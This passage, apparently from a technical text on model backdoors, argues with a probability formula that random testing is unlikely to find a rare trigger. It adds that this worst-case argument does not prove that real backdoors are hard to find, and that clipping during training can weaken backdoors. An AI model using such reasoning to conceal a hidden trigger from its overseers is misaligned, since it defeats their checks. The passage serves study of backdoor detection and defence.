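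Random testing does not help much if the trigger is rare. If trigger inputs are a fraction $p$ of all inputs, $T$ random tests find at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^T$. For a trigger that occurs once in a trillion inputs, a million tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

The formula argument applies to the worst case and does not show that the backdoors attackers produce through ordinary training are hard to find. Many may be easy to find. The argument also concerns detecting a backdoor in a finished model, whereas clipping can weaken one during training without detecting it.
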